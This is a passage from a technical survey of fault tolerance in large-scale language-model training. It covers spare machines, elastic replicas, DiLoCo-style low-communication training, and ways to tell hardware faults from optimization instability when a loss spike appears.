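After removing a machine, ByteRobust replaces it with a standby that has already passed its tests and has the training software installed. Wan and colleagues treat failures as independent and use the binomial distribution to calculate how many standbys will be enough 99 percent of the time. If each of 1,024 machines has a 0.1 percent chance of failing on a given day, three standbys are enough on 98 percent of days and four on 99.6 percent, so the rule gives four, which is also the number ByteDance used for a job of this size. The independence assumption does not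 hold when a network switch fails and takes out 32 machines at once. In that case the system uses its standbys and requests the remaining machines in the normal way.

Standbys also need a usable checkpoint. Since ByteRobust may remove a whole parallel group, it stores each GPU's backup on a machine outside all the groups that GPU belongs to. On a three-month run with 9,600 GPUs, goodput reached 97 percent.

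Supercomputing centres have automated less of this. Their machines run many different jobs, and a job that loses a node usually ends and returns to the queue. Graziani and colleagues propose that the queueing software detect node failures and replace the failed nodes with spares, reserved in advance according to how many failures are expected. This is essentially ByteDance's method, proposed for simulations. A scientific assistant that could help a supercomputing centre build it would already know most of what a training cluster needs.

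### Continuing without the failed part

Restarting after every failure becomes impractical on the largest clusters. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes and take 10 minutes to restart, which would leave only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44 percent, for training. One part of the restart, setting up the connections between GPUs, takes longer on larger clusters. It took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

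Their alternative is to let the rest of the run continue. They divided 98,304 GPUs into 12 data-parallel replicas, each with a complete copy of the model spread over 8,192 GPUs. After a failure, the run proceeds as follows:

1. The other replicas notice that one has stopped responding, with a timeout of 60 seconds.
2. In each healthy replica, the GPUs check whether they all completed the gradient exchange. If they did, they update the model. Otherwise they discard the gradients and repeat the step. This resembles two-phase commit, a standard protocol for keeping databases consistent.
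3. The 11 healthy replicas form a new ring for the all-reduce and continue training, while the failed replica receives new hardware and restarts.
4. When it is ready, the restarted replica copies the current model and optimizer state from the healthy ones while they compute the next step. At the end of that step, it contributes a gradient of zero.

The zero gradient lets the restarted replica catch up without making the others wait. The zero doesn't change the total, and the restarted replica applies that total to the same parameters as the other replicas, so it ends up with the same updated model.

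If an 18-minute period includes a complete stall of 3 minutes and another 7 minutes on 11 of 12 replicas, the effective training time is (8 + 7 × 11/12)/18, or 80 percent. In the experiment, the failure stalled the run for about 3 minutes, and the replica's return stalled it for another 100 seconds, which would lower the effective training time to 72 percent. The team traced 90 seconds of the first stall to a bug and to a feature that smooths power consumption. It found fixes for both but had not yet repeated the test.

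The benefit also depends heavily on the failure rate. At the per-GPU failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a 100,000-GPU job would have a failure every 50 minutes instead of every 18. Ordinary restarts would then achieve 80 percent and the new method about 93 percent.

Most simulations cannot continue in this way. As Graziani and colleagues point out, a fluid or climate simulation that loses a node loses part of the region it is modeling, and must return to the last checkpoint. Programmers can get similar protection for simulations by running every process twice. *FTHP-MPI* (2025) describes a library that does this for MPI programs, but half of the processes are then duplicates. Training needs no extra duplicates, because data parallelism already uses several copies of the model. These copies take up memory, so Meta settled on 10 to 20 large replicas instead of many small ones.

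### Whether the smaller batch is safe

While a replica is missing, each step uses less data. Whether this harms the model is a question about learning, though much of the answer comes from statistics. A smaller batch gives a noisier gradient, but losing one of 12 replicas increases the random error by only about 4 percent (a factor of √(12/11)), provided the program divides by the number of examples that remain. Physicists who average the random histories of many simulated particles can also discard those from a dead processor. In both cases, the missing samples must be typical of the rest. If one kind of document tended to crash the program, dropping the affected replicas would gradually remove that kind of document from the training data. Meta's machine-learning experts required the run to train on every batch exactly once, so a replica that returns resumes at the point in its data where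 it failed.

Engineers cannot determine from statistics what to do with the learning rate when a replica is missing. They could leave it alone, reduce it in proportion to the batch (by 8 percent for one missing replica), or reduce it with the square root of the batch (by 4 percent). Salpekar and colleagues compared these choices on 256 GPUs, using mixture-of-experts models with 3 billion active parameters and 500 billion tokens of text. In the harshest test, they removed three replicas at a time for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps. The loss fluctuated during the outages and then returned to that of an undisturbed run, and results on coding, reasoning, mathematics and general text followed the same pattern. The square-root rule generally worked better than the proportional one and smoothed the fluctuations, but the models also recovered with an unchanged learning rate.

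There is much less evidence at full scale, only one short run in which training progressed as expected. The team acknowledges that results from 256 GPUs may not carry over to 100,000, but almost nobody can afford several full-scale runs to compare.

An assistant with no training in machine learning could probably devise the method from a description of data parallelism and a knowledge of statistics. It would not know in advance that the finished model would be as good. That knowledge is contingent, but a user could easily supply it, as with the limit on batch size. In Meta's tests, even an engineer who ignored the learning rate would have produced an equally good model.

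## Training with infrequent communication

Good scheduling hides communication behind computation, but ordinary data parallelism still has to average the gradients after every step. Over a slow link, the averaging takes far longer than the computing, so no schedule can hide it. Low-communication training instead changes the optimizer so that groups of processors work alone for many steps between exchanges. The best-known method is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication), which a team at Google DeepMind published in 2023.

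### The DiLoCo algorithm

Several groups of processors, called workers, each hold a copy of the model and a share of the training data. One round goes as follows:

1. Every worker starts from the same weights, θ.
2. Each worker trains alone for H steps with an ordinary inner optimizer, usually a variant of Adam, and arrives at its own weights, θ_m.
3. Each worker computes how far its weights have moved, Δ_m = θ − θ_m, and an all-reduce averages these changes to give Δ.
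4. An outer optimizer treats Δ as if it were a gradient and updates θ. The next round starts from the result.

The outer optimizer is normally gradient descent with Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running sum B of past changes:

B ← μB + Δ, θ ← θ − η(Δ + μB),

where μ sets how much of the past to keep and η is the outer learning rate. Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and two workers move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The average change is 0.08. In the first round, with μ = 0.9 and η = 0.8, the new weight is 1 − 0.8 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08), or 0.878, which is further than either worker went. Plain averaging would give 0.92. The 2023 study found that momentum produced much better models than averaging, according to Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*.

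The method comes from machine learning rather than supercomputing. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) traces it to federated averaging, in which consumer devices train a shared model without sending their data to a server. If each device takes one step of plain gradient descent before averaging, and all use the same number of examples, federated averaging is the same as data parallelism. With more steps, the devices compute gradients at different weights, so the final model differs from the one data parallelism would produce.

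### The traffic saved

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters that up to 20 participants at a time trained over the internet, with H = 30. At 2 bytes per number, the gradients take 144 GB, and in a ring all-reduce among 20 participants, each sends 1.9 times that amount. The table shows what 30 steps would require on the 110-megabit uplink the team assumed.

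| Method | Data each participant sends | Time to send it |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, 30 exchanges | 8.2 TB | 6.9 days |
| DiLoCo, one exchange | 274 GB | 5.5 hours |
| One exchange with compression | 2 GB | 2.4 minutes |

The 30 steps take 20 minutes to compute, so communicating less by a factor of H, as DiLoCo does, is not enough by itself. Lidin and colleagues also divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. Each participant kept the changes it did not send, reduced them by 5 percent, and added them to those of the next round, so small changes that repeatedly went in the same direction were eventually sent.

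The team reports 70 seconds of communication per round, so the GPUs were computing 94.5 percent of the time. That is hard to reconcile with the stated link speeds. Uploading 2 GB would take twice that long, and downloading the other participants' changes at 500 megabits per second would take about ten minutes. Perhaps the links were faster than the limits, or the limits applied to each of a participant's GPUs. Even at the stated speeds, the GPUs would have been computing more than 60 percent of the time.

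### Sending one fragment at a time

DiLoCo leaves the link idle for most of a round and then sends all the weights at once. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times. With 24 fragments and H = 24, the workers exchange one fragment at every step. For the 72-billion-parameter model, a fragment would be 6 GB. The workers keep training during the exchange and receive the averaged fragment a few steps later, by which time their own copies have changed.

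A short delay in applying the average does little harm, but a long one raises the loss noticeably. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) tests a variant of DiLoCo that applies each average a whole round late. On a model with 134 million parameters and four workers, the final loss was 3.117, compared with 2.961 for ordinary DiLoCo. The paper's own method keeps two sets of weights, and the workers train one set while the network averages the changes to the other. This hides as much communication as the late variant, but the loss was only 2.988. On a 500-million-parameter model and a link of half a gigabit per second, the method cut the time per round from 101 to 54 seconds and left the loss almost unchanged (2.561 instead of 2.557).

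### Letting the workers run independently

In both versions, all the workers still have to wait for the slowest. Decoupled DiLoCo removes this wait. Each group of processors, now called a learner, trains without pausing, and a separate program on ordinary CPUs, called the syncer, combines the results:

1. After each step, every learner reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
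2. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. In most of the experiments the quorum was one.
3. If there is time to spare, the syncer waits a little longer for others to report. This is the grace window.
4. The syncer fetches the fragment from the learners that reported, combines their changes, takes an outer step and sends out the result.
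5. Each learner overwrites its own copy of the fragment when the new one arrives.

If steps take 10 seconds and a fragment may arrive two steps late, the syncer has 20 seconds. If it needs 3 seconds to reach a quorum and 5 to exchange the fragment, it has 12 seconds to spare, and the grace window may use part of that time.

The syncer gives each learner a weight of

tokens × (tokens / steps).

A learner that took 24 steps of a million tokens each gets twice the weight of one that took 12 such steps, and four times the weight of one that took 24 steps of half a million tokens. Douillard and colleagues describe this weighting as quantity times quality, because they think a change built up over fewer, larger steps is better. They base this on intuition and do not derive it. The rest of the system relies on standard computer science, such as a 1985 algorithm by Chandy and Lamport for saving a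 consistent snapshot of processes that never all stop at the same time.

Douillard and colleagues trained dense models (models without experts) with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, using eight learners. At each size, the models matched a data-parallel baseline on text and image benchmarks. Google DeepMind (2026) also reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

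The results for very large clusters come from simulating failures, without training a model. The table shows the simulated goodput. An elastic run is one that can shrink to the healthy chips after a failure.

| Simulated arrangement | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, not elastic | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Data parallelism, elastic | 88% | 58% | 40% |
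| 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

The simulation assumes that each chip fails once a year, so with 2.4 million chips, one fails every 13 seconds. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, the rate was about one interruption per GPU every nine and a half years. At that rate, 2.4 million chips would fail about as often as 250,000 do in the simulation, and elastic data parallelism would reach a goodput of more than 80 percent. Decoupling would still help, but much less than it does in the last column.

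In one experiment, researchers simulated a record of failures for 1.2 million chips and applied it to a real training run, on far fewer chips, of a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. With eight learners, the average text score was 69.8, compared with 69.7 for elastic data parallelism under the same failures. The image scores were 58.6 and 59.4, respectively.

Goodput can be high even when the quality of the model declines. Douillard and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on eight learners of unequal speed, with three different rules for the syncer.

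| Syncer's rule | Goodput | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Proceed as soon as one reports | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Proceed after one, with a grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace window, the syncer usually merged one learner at a time. No processor was idle, so an engineer looking only at a profile would have had no reason to prefer the third rule to the second.

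### Quality as workers multiply

Models trained with DiLoCo get worse as the number of workers grows. Horoi and colleagues measured this while holding total computation fixed, and tested a remedy they call IsoLoCo. The table shows how much higher the final loss was than with data parallelism.

| Model and number of workers | DiLoCo | IsoLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| 178 million parameters, 8 workers | 2.4% | 0.3% |
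| 178 million parameters, 64 workers | 10.9% | 6.3% |
| 178 million parameters, 128 workers | 16.5% | 9.7% |
| 512 million parameters, 64 workers | 8.7% | 3.2% |

These increases in loss are large. With 64 workers, DiLoCo trained the 512-million-parameter model to a loss of 2.863, hardly better than the 2.881 that data parallelism reached with a model about a third of the size. The workers shared a fixed batch, so at 128 workers each one trained on only two sequences of 2,048 tokens per step. The increase is smaller for larger models, but the comparison at 64 workers covers only these two sizes.

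IsoLoCo changes the outer step. The averaged change to a weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. A few patterns usually dominate. IsoLoCo replaces every strength with their average and then applies Nesterov momentum. In a test with eight workers, weakening only the dominant patterns gave nearly the whole benefit. Horoi and colleagues took the idea from research on merging separately fine-tuned models and say they have no proof that the method converges.

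The number of steps between exchanges, H, also matters, and exchanging more often can make the model worse, which a simulation programmer would not expect. With four workers and the 134-million-parameter model, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues measured a DiLoCo loss of 3.016 at H = 75, 2.961 at H = 30 and 3.034 at H = 5. They kept the other settings constant, and retuning them for H = 5 might have removed the difference.

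Published DiLoCo settings do not always transfer to new projects. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) added DiLoCo to nanochat, a small open-source project that trains a chatbot from scratch. They trained a model of about 550 million parameters on eight workers, taking H = 100 and the other settings from a scaling study for models of about that size. The loss fell smoothly but stayed 0.15 to 0.20 above that of the data-parallel run. After fine-tuning for conversation, the data-parallel model answered 33 percent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The DiLoCo model answered 25 percent correctly, which is what guessing among four answers would give. Fine-tuning the DiLoCo model with ordinary data parallelism did not close the gap.

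Acker and colleagues suspect that the workers' internal representations drifted apart irreversibly. But they did not test this directly, and badly chosen settings or a programming error could have had the same effect. Horoi and colleagues saw a gap of only 0.04 with a model of similar size, eight workers and H = 30. Lidin and colleagues also fine-tuned their much larger model into a working chatbot. So the nanochat result is weak evidence against DiLoCo in general, but it shows that a team can follow the literature and still get a poor model.

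### The largest run over the internet

Covenant-72B was the largest training run over ordinary internet links when Lidin and colleagues published it in March 2026. It used about 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, and an average of 17 contributed to each round. Anyone could join, but each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs.

An open run needs protection against useless or dishonest contributions. A validator tested a sample of the submitted changes by measuring the loss on a small amount of data before and after applying them. It also gave a negative score to participants whose changes helped more on random data than on the data they were supposed to use. The system scaled each contribution relative to the median size so no single participant could dominate.

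When fewer participants joined the run than expected, the team held the inner learning rate constant for 13,500 steps to stretch the schedule. Late in training the loss stopped improving, and the team found that cutting the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 helped. The outer step used no momentum, although momentum had seemed very important in the original DiLoCo.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, compared with 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on almost twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6 percent, compared with 84.3 for LLaMA-2-70B. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and used different data, so we can't tell from these scores how much the slow links reduced quality. Measuring that would require a second 72-billion-parameter training run in a data centre.

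*Agora* (2026), by Pluralis Research, describes a run with more participants but about one-eighteenth of the computation. 330 machines, most with consumer GPUs, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. Each machine held only one pipeline stage, so none needed enough memory for the whole model.

### How supercomputing avoids communication

Numerical analysts have been reducing communication for much longer, and they can often prove what effect the reduction will have. In an asynchronous iteration, each processor updates its own unknowns using the values it last received from the others. For example, the equations x = 0.5y + 1 and y = 0.5x + 1 have the solution x = y = 2. If the processor updating x has a value of y that is wrong by 0.8, its new x will be wrong by 0.4. The error is halved in this way even when the value of y is old, so the errors still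 shrink to zero as long as both processors keep updating and the delays have a limit.

Chazan and Miranker turned this into an exact condition in 1969. Write the equations as x = Bx + c, where x is now the list of all the unknowns. The iteration converges for every pattern of limited delays if and only if

ρ(|B|) < 1,

where |B| is the matrix B without its minus signs and ρ is the size of the largest eigenvalue. For example, let B have the rows (0.6, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.6). Then ρ(B) is 0.85, so the iteration converges when the processors wait for each other. But ρ(|B|) is 1.2, so some patterns of delay make it fail. A programmer can find this out before starting the run.

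Communication-avoiding Krylov methods reduce the number of exchanges in another way. A Krylov solver, such as the conjugate gradient method, repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix of the equations and computes a few sums over all processors. A communication-avoiding version fetches s layers of ghost cells instead of one, does s multiplications in a row, and then combines the sums into a single all-reduce. In exact arithmetic, this gives the same answer as s ordinary iterations.

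Rounding limits how large s can be, because repeated multiplication turns the vectors in the same direction. If the two largest eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5, ten multiplications shrink the second component about a thousandfold relative to the first. The solver can then no longer distinguish the vectors accurately. Numerical analysts have derived bounds on the resulting error, and can often use a larger s by choosing a better set of vectors.

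DiLoCo has some theory too, but it covers fewer questions. Kopyshevskiy and colleagues list convergence guarantees for the basic algorithm and put question marks beside Streaming DiLoCo and two other variants that overlap communication with computation. For their own method, they prove that the gradient becomes small on average, up to a remainder that depends on noise in the data. The proof assumes plain gradient descent in both loops, whereas their experiments typically used a variant of Adam in the inner loop and Nesterov momentum in the outer loop. It also assumes a limit on how fast the gradient can change, which nobody can calculate in advance for a language model. A small gradient also does not guarantee a low loss, and an engineer could not use the theorem to choose between H = 30 and H = 100.

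### Whether engineering and learning can be separated

Systems engineering and learning theory seem inseparable in low-communication training. In the syncer experiment, changing the rule for how long to wait for slow machines changed the image score by 11 points at the same goodput. H likewise sets both the traffic and the quality of the model. In a communication-avoiding solver, an engineer can choose s for speed within a known limit on accuracy, but no such limit exists for H.

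But the researchers made these choices by training models and comparing losses, not from learning theory, and a numerical programmer could do the same. Horoi and colleagues tried four values of the outer momentum and at least 16 of the outer learning rate on their smallest model. They reused the best values on larger models because earlier work had found that these hardly change with model size. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, one of the small runs takes about three hours on an H100 GPU at 40 percent of its peak speed, so 64 combinations would take less than 200 GPU-hours for each inner learning rate. The compression, the snapshots and the calculation of spare time also need no knowledge of how models learn.

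An assistant trained only on scientific computing would start with two wrong expectations. It would expect from asynchronous iterations that old values only slow progress, and from solvers in general that exchanging data more often does not make the answer worse. It could lose several runs before it questioned either. A short prompt could correct both and supply the algorithm, but knowing the algorithm was not enough for Acker's team. Their loss curve looked healthy, and they saw how much worse the model was only when they compared it with an ordinary data-parallel run.

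## Telling faulty hardware from unstable optimization

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the training error of a run that had been improving smoothly. Some spikes fade within a few steps, and others ruin the model. A defective chip, an unstable optimizer, numerical rounding, unusual data or a bug can cause one, and the loss curve often looks the same in each case. An engineer who misdiagnoses the spike may leave a defective chip in the run, or spend hours testing working machines when the optimizer is at fault.

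### How optimization alone makes a spike

The simplest cause of unstable optimization is a step that is too long. Suppose the loss is L = ½hw², where w is a single weight and h is the curvature. The gradient is hw, so a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate α multiplies w by 1 − αh. If αh = 1.5, the weight halves in size at each step. If αh = 2.4, each step multiplies the weight by −1.4, so it jumps across the minimum and lands further from it than before. After ten steps the loss is more than 800 times as large. In a large model the curvature changes during training, so a learning rate that worked for weeks can become too high.

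Adam can also lengthen its own steps. For each weight w with gradient g, it computes

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g,

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²,

w ← w − α m/(√v + ε),

where m and v are the running averages of the gradient and its square, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. (A correction that matters only early in training is left out.) With a steady gradient, m/√v is 1 and the weight moves by α at each step.

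With the usual β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m averages roughly the last ten gradients and v roughly the last thousand squared gradients. If the gradient suddenly grows from 1 to 10 and stays there, m adjusts long before v does. After ten steps, m is 10 − 9 × 0.9¹⁰, or 6.9, and v is 100 − 99 × 0.999¹⁰, or 2.0, so the update is 6.9/√2.0, about 4.9 times its normal size. With β₂ = 0.95, v would be 41 by then, and the update would be only 1.1 times normal.

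| Steps after the jump | Update with β₂ = 0.999 | Update with β₂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 1.0 |

The longer steps may move the weights to a region where gradients are even larger, which makes the spike grow. Engineers limit this danger by clipping, which scales the whole gradient down whenever its length exceeds a threshold. But if the gradient's usual length is 0.1 and the threshold is 1, a tenfold rise won't trigger clipping.

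### Rounding as a cause

The last layer of a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In exact arithmetic, adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. But between 512 and 1,024, BF16 can represent only multiples of 4. Logits of 3 and 5 make the second token 7.4 times as likely as the first. If both logits drift upwards by 1,000, they round to 1,004 and the tokens become equally likely.

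Adam causes such a drift because it rescales each weight's gradient separately. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) tracks the drift in models with 28 million parameters, trained on about 28 times the usual amount of data for that size. When the last layer used BF16, the loss looked normal for a long time, then rose and did not recover. It rose sooner when that layer's weights were also stored in BF16. When the last layer used 32-bit arithmetic, all five runs stayed stable, although the logits still grew.

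Three remedies that need less computation also worked: penalizing large logits, subtracting the average from the output weights after each step, and replacing Adam with gradient descent and momentum in the last layer only. Chen and colleagues used learning rates far above normal to provoke the failure in small models, and they acknowledge that large models may behave differently.

*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows how rounding in the loss calculation can cause spikes in another way. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the correct answer's logit exceeds the others by about 16, the program rounds its probability to exactly 1. Its gradient becomes zero, while tiny gradients for the wrong answers remain. The correct and wrong answers' gradients should sum to zero, and because they no longer do, the last layer's weights and inputs drift in opposite directions. Eventually the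 correct answer loses its lead on some examples, and their gradients return.

By then v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, has shrunk, so Adam makes too large an update. In a worked example, the gradient jumps from 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, and with a learning rate of 0.001 the weight moves by about 4 × 10⁻⁴. Liu and colleagues measured updates of that size at the spike, about 40 times larger than just before it. Switching only the loss calculation to 64-bit arithmetic removed the spikes.

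Most of these models were small classifiers that saw their whole data set at every step. In ordinary training with batches, some examples always keep their gradients, so Liu and colleagues do not expect a visible spike. When they computed the loss of a 110-million-parameter language model in 64-bit arithmetic, the model's average logit reached 498, compared with 183 in 32-bit. Applying the remedy from the first experiments to a language model could make the drift worse.

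### What defective chips do

Silent data corruption is hard to study because cloud providers remove faulty machines when they find them. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues obtained 15 nodes that had failed a provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. They trained the same model on both, using a compiler that fixes the order of every operation. With this compiler, healthy nodes produced results identical to the last bit, so any difference within a pair had to come from the faulty node.

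They first compared the results of each attention and feed-forward block, and copied the healthy values over the faulty ones so that errors could not accumulate. Twelve of the 15 nodes produced errors. In the forward attention results, 2.9 percent of the values were wrong on the worst node, and fewer than one in a trillion on the mildest. The errors came in bursts, and some values were off by a factor of more than 100.

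Next, they let errors accumulate within a training step and reset the weights after it. The error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1 percent of the gradient's length, which is small compared with the noise from a limited batch.

Finally, Ma and colleagues let each faulty node and its healthy partner train without correction. The loss on the two nodes stayed almost identical, but their weights drifted steadily apart. One faulty node matched its partner exactly for 450 steps before drifting. The weights drifted at similar speeds on most nodes, even though the nodes' error rates differed enormously. Ma and colleagues conclude that the faults only start the divergence and that training amplifies it, much as a weather model amplifies a tiny change in its starting data.

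They also fine-tuned an existing 7-billion-parameter model on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the faulty nodes produced models about as accurate as the healthy node's, and their answers differed no more than they would have from reordering the training data. On one set, however, the loss spiked on several nodes. Most of these runs recovered, but on one node the spike came near the end, and the finished model answered no questions correctly.

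None of the faulty nodes caused a spike in training from scratch, though those runs were short and used a single node each. In a large run, averaging with healthy machines would dilute a modest error but not an infinite value.

### Faults injected on purpose

Ma and colleagues studied hardware with real defects, so they could not control where or when the defects caused errors. Injecting artificial faults gives researchers that control, but they have to assume what a fault looks like.

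Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped single bits inside matrix multiplications on one GPU. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect, which makes sense because flipping the fourth-lowest exponent bit of a BF16 number from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 256. Faults in the forward pass mostly faded immediately, but those in the backward pass corrupted the gradient and therefore the weights.

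They also found that clipping can waste a batch. If one corrupted value makes the gradient's length infinite, clipping multiplies the whole gradient by 1/∞, or zero, and Adam continues in its old direction. In data-parallel training, a corrupted value from one GPU could waste a step for thousands of others.

The proposed remedy is to watch for sudden changes in the size of Adam's updates and recompute the suspicious step. In a test on a 60-million-parameter model, faults about every 100 steps raised the loss after 10,000 steps from 3.50 to 3.61. Recomputing brought it back to 3.50, and the monitoring slowed training by about 1 percent. But the experiment switched the fault off during recomputation, and a real defect might corrupt the recomputed step too.

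The height of a loss spike is a poor guide to the damage from a fault. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected brief faults into different parts of two small language models. In the forward pass, faults in the attention queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the largest error at the end. Faults in the values and the feed-forward blocks caused tall spikes that faded.

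The largest study, *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026), simulated permanent defects in the circuit design of Nvidia's H100. It recorded the wrong results that escaped the chip's own error checks and replayed them in 7,664 training runs of two GPT-2 models. Between 57 and 76 percent of the runs ended within 1 percent of normal perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The number format influenced how the other runs failed. The table gives the figures for the smaller model.

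| Format | Runs that crashed | Runs that finished with an altered result |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 16.7% | 11.0% |
| BF16 | 26.9% | 6.3% |
| FP8 | 41.9% | 0.5% |

FP8 has so little range that a large error usually becomes an invalid value and stops the run, which makes the error noticeable. In FP16, more of the damage went unnoticed. The percentages depend on how often the researchers injected faults, so they do not predict how often a real run will fail. These experiments also cannot show what share of the spikes in real runs comes from hardware.

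### Scoring a spike

A diagnosis should begin by checking that there is something to explain. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six language models and scores every training step by

z = (y − M)/(1.4826 × D),

where y is the loss at that step, M the median loss over a recent window of 1 percent of the run, and D the median distance from it. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal the standard deviation if the noise follows a bell curve. Medians are useful here because earlier spikes hardly affect them. A spike begins when z exceeds 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps. In one case the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07, which looks minor on a graph, but z was about 15. The loss was normal again at the next step.

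| Model | Steps | Spikes in the final run | Spikes in discarded training | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion parameters | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36 billion, with experts | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375 billion, first phase | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 |
| 375 billion, second phase | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 |

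A rollback here means returning to a checkpoint before the latest one. Discarded training means any training the team lost by resuming from a checkpoint, including the latest. Counting only the final run would leave out more than two thirds of the spikes in the largest model's first phase.

All these models used β₂ = 0.95 and clipping, so a slow running average cannot fully explain spikes. The K2 Team suspects the learning rate, which stayed at its peak in every run except the smallest model's. In that run it fell gradually, and 91 percent of the spikes came in the first 40 percent of training, compared with 43 to 67 percent in the other runs. The smallest model also differed in size and amount of data, so this comparison is only suggestive.

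The length of the gradient helped predict a spike only in the last ten steps before it, when the spike may already have begun.

### Testing the machines

After confirming a spike, an engineer should test the hardware before changing the training method, because a gentler method can hide a defective chip. ByteDance's engineers run Nvidia's diagnostic program and network tests when the loss or the gradient's length grows fivefold or becomes an invalid value. They can remove a machine that fails, but one that passes may still be faulty. Wan and colleagues report that Nvidia's program finds only 70 percent of faults of this kind.

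The engineers therefore follow it with a bit-wise comparison. Every machine loads the same small reference model and weights, runs one training step on the same input, and reports the result. The reference model has the same structure as the one being trained, including mixture-of-experts layers if that model has them. Healthy machines produce identical bits, so the engineers remove any machine whose result differs.

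A one-step test can easily miss an intermittent fault. If a chip makes an error in 1 percent of steps, the test will miss it 99 percent of the time, and catching it with 95 percent probability takes about 300 steps. The error rate can also depend on the workload. One node in Ma and colleagues' study made errors at every step when it ran at nearly full speed, but very few when frequent comparisons slowed it down. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find a set of faulty GPUs.

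If every machine passes, ByteDance's system restarts the run and then undoes recent code changes, as it does after a crash. If neither helps, it replays the job on groups of machines. Suppose there are 24, numbered from 0 to 23:

1. The system forms six groups of four neighbours and runs a smaller version of the job on each. The group with machines 12 to 15 fails.
2. It forms six new groups, putting together machines whose numbers leave the same remainder when divided by 6. The group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails.
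3. Only machine 13 was in both failing groups, so the system removes it.

The method assumes that one machine is faulty and that the fault appears in both rounds. ByteDance took 71 minutes on average to resolve an invalid value, compared with a minute and a half for an ordinary GPU error.

### Replaying the step

The most informative test is to rerun the same steps from the last checkpoint with the same data, first on the same machines and then on others.

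| Same machines | Other machines | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Spike returns | Spike returns | Data, code, optimizer, or a checkpoint that an earlier hardware fault damaged; errors on the first machines during these steps are ruled out as the cause |
| Spike returns | No spike | A repeatable fault on the first machines |
| No spike | No spike | A passing fault, if the program is deterministic; otherwise unknown |
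| No spike | Spike returns | A fault on the new machines, or a run so unstable that rounding decides |

Replaying a run gives a clear answer only if the program is deterministic. The result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. In 32-bit arithmetic, 10⁸ + 1 − 10⁸ gives 0 from left to right, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. GPUs often add numbers in whatever order they arrive, so two replays on healthy hardware can differ slightly, and an unstable run can amplify the difference into a spike. If the program isn't deterministic, an engineer has to replay the run several times and compare how often spikes occur. Changing to another type of GPU also changes the rounding, so the engineer can still compare spikes but not exact bits.

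MIST, a chemistry model, had spikes that recurred on three kinds of GPU. All three are very unlikely to have had defects with the same effect, so the cause was probably in the data, the code or the optimization, though comparing GPUs cannot show which.

### Rolling back, skipping data and changing the optimizer

Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss of the 375-billion-parameter K2 model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team repeatedly resumed from step 199,500. Of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five had a spike within the next four steps. Spikes otherwise came less than once in 700 steps, so neither coincidence nor a passing hardware fault during the replays could explain the pattern. The team then went back to step 196,000, and the run passed the same point without a spike.

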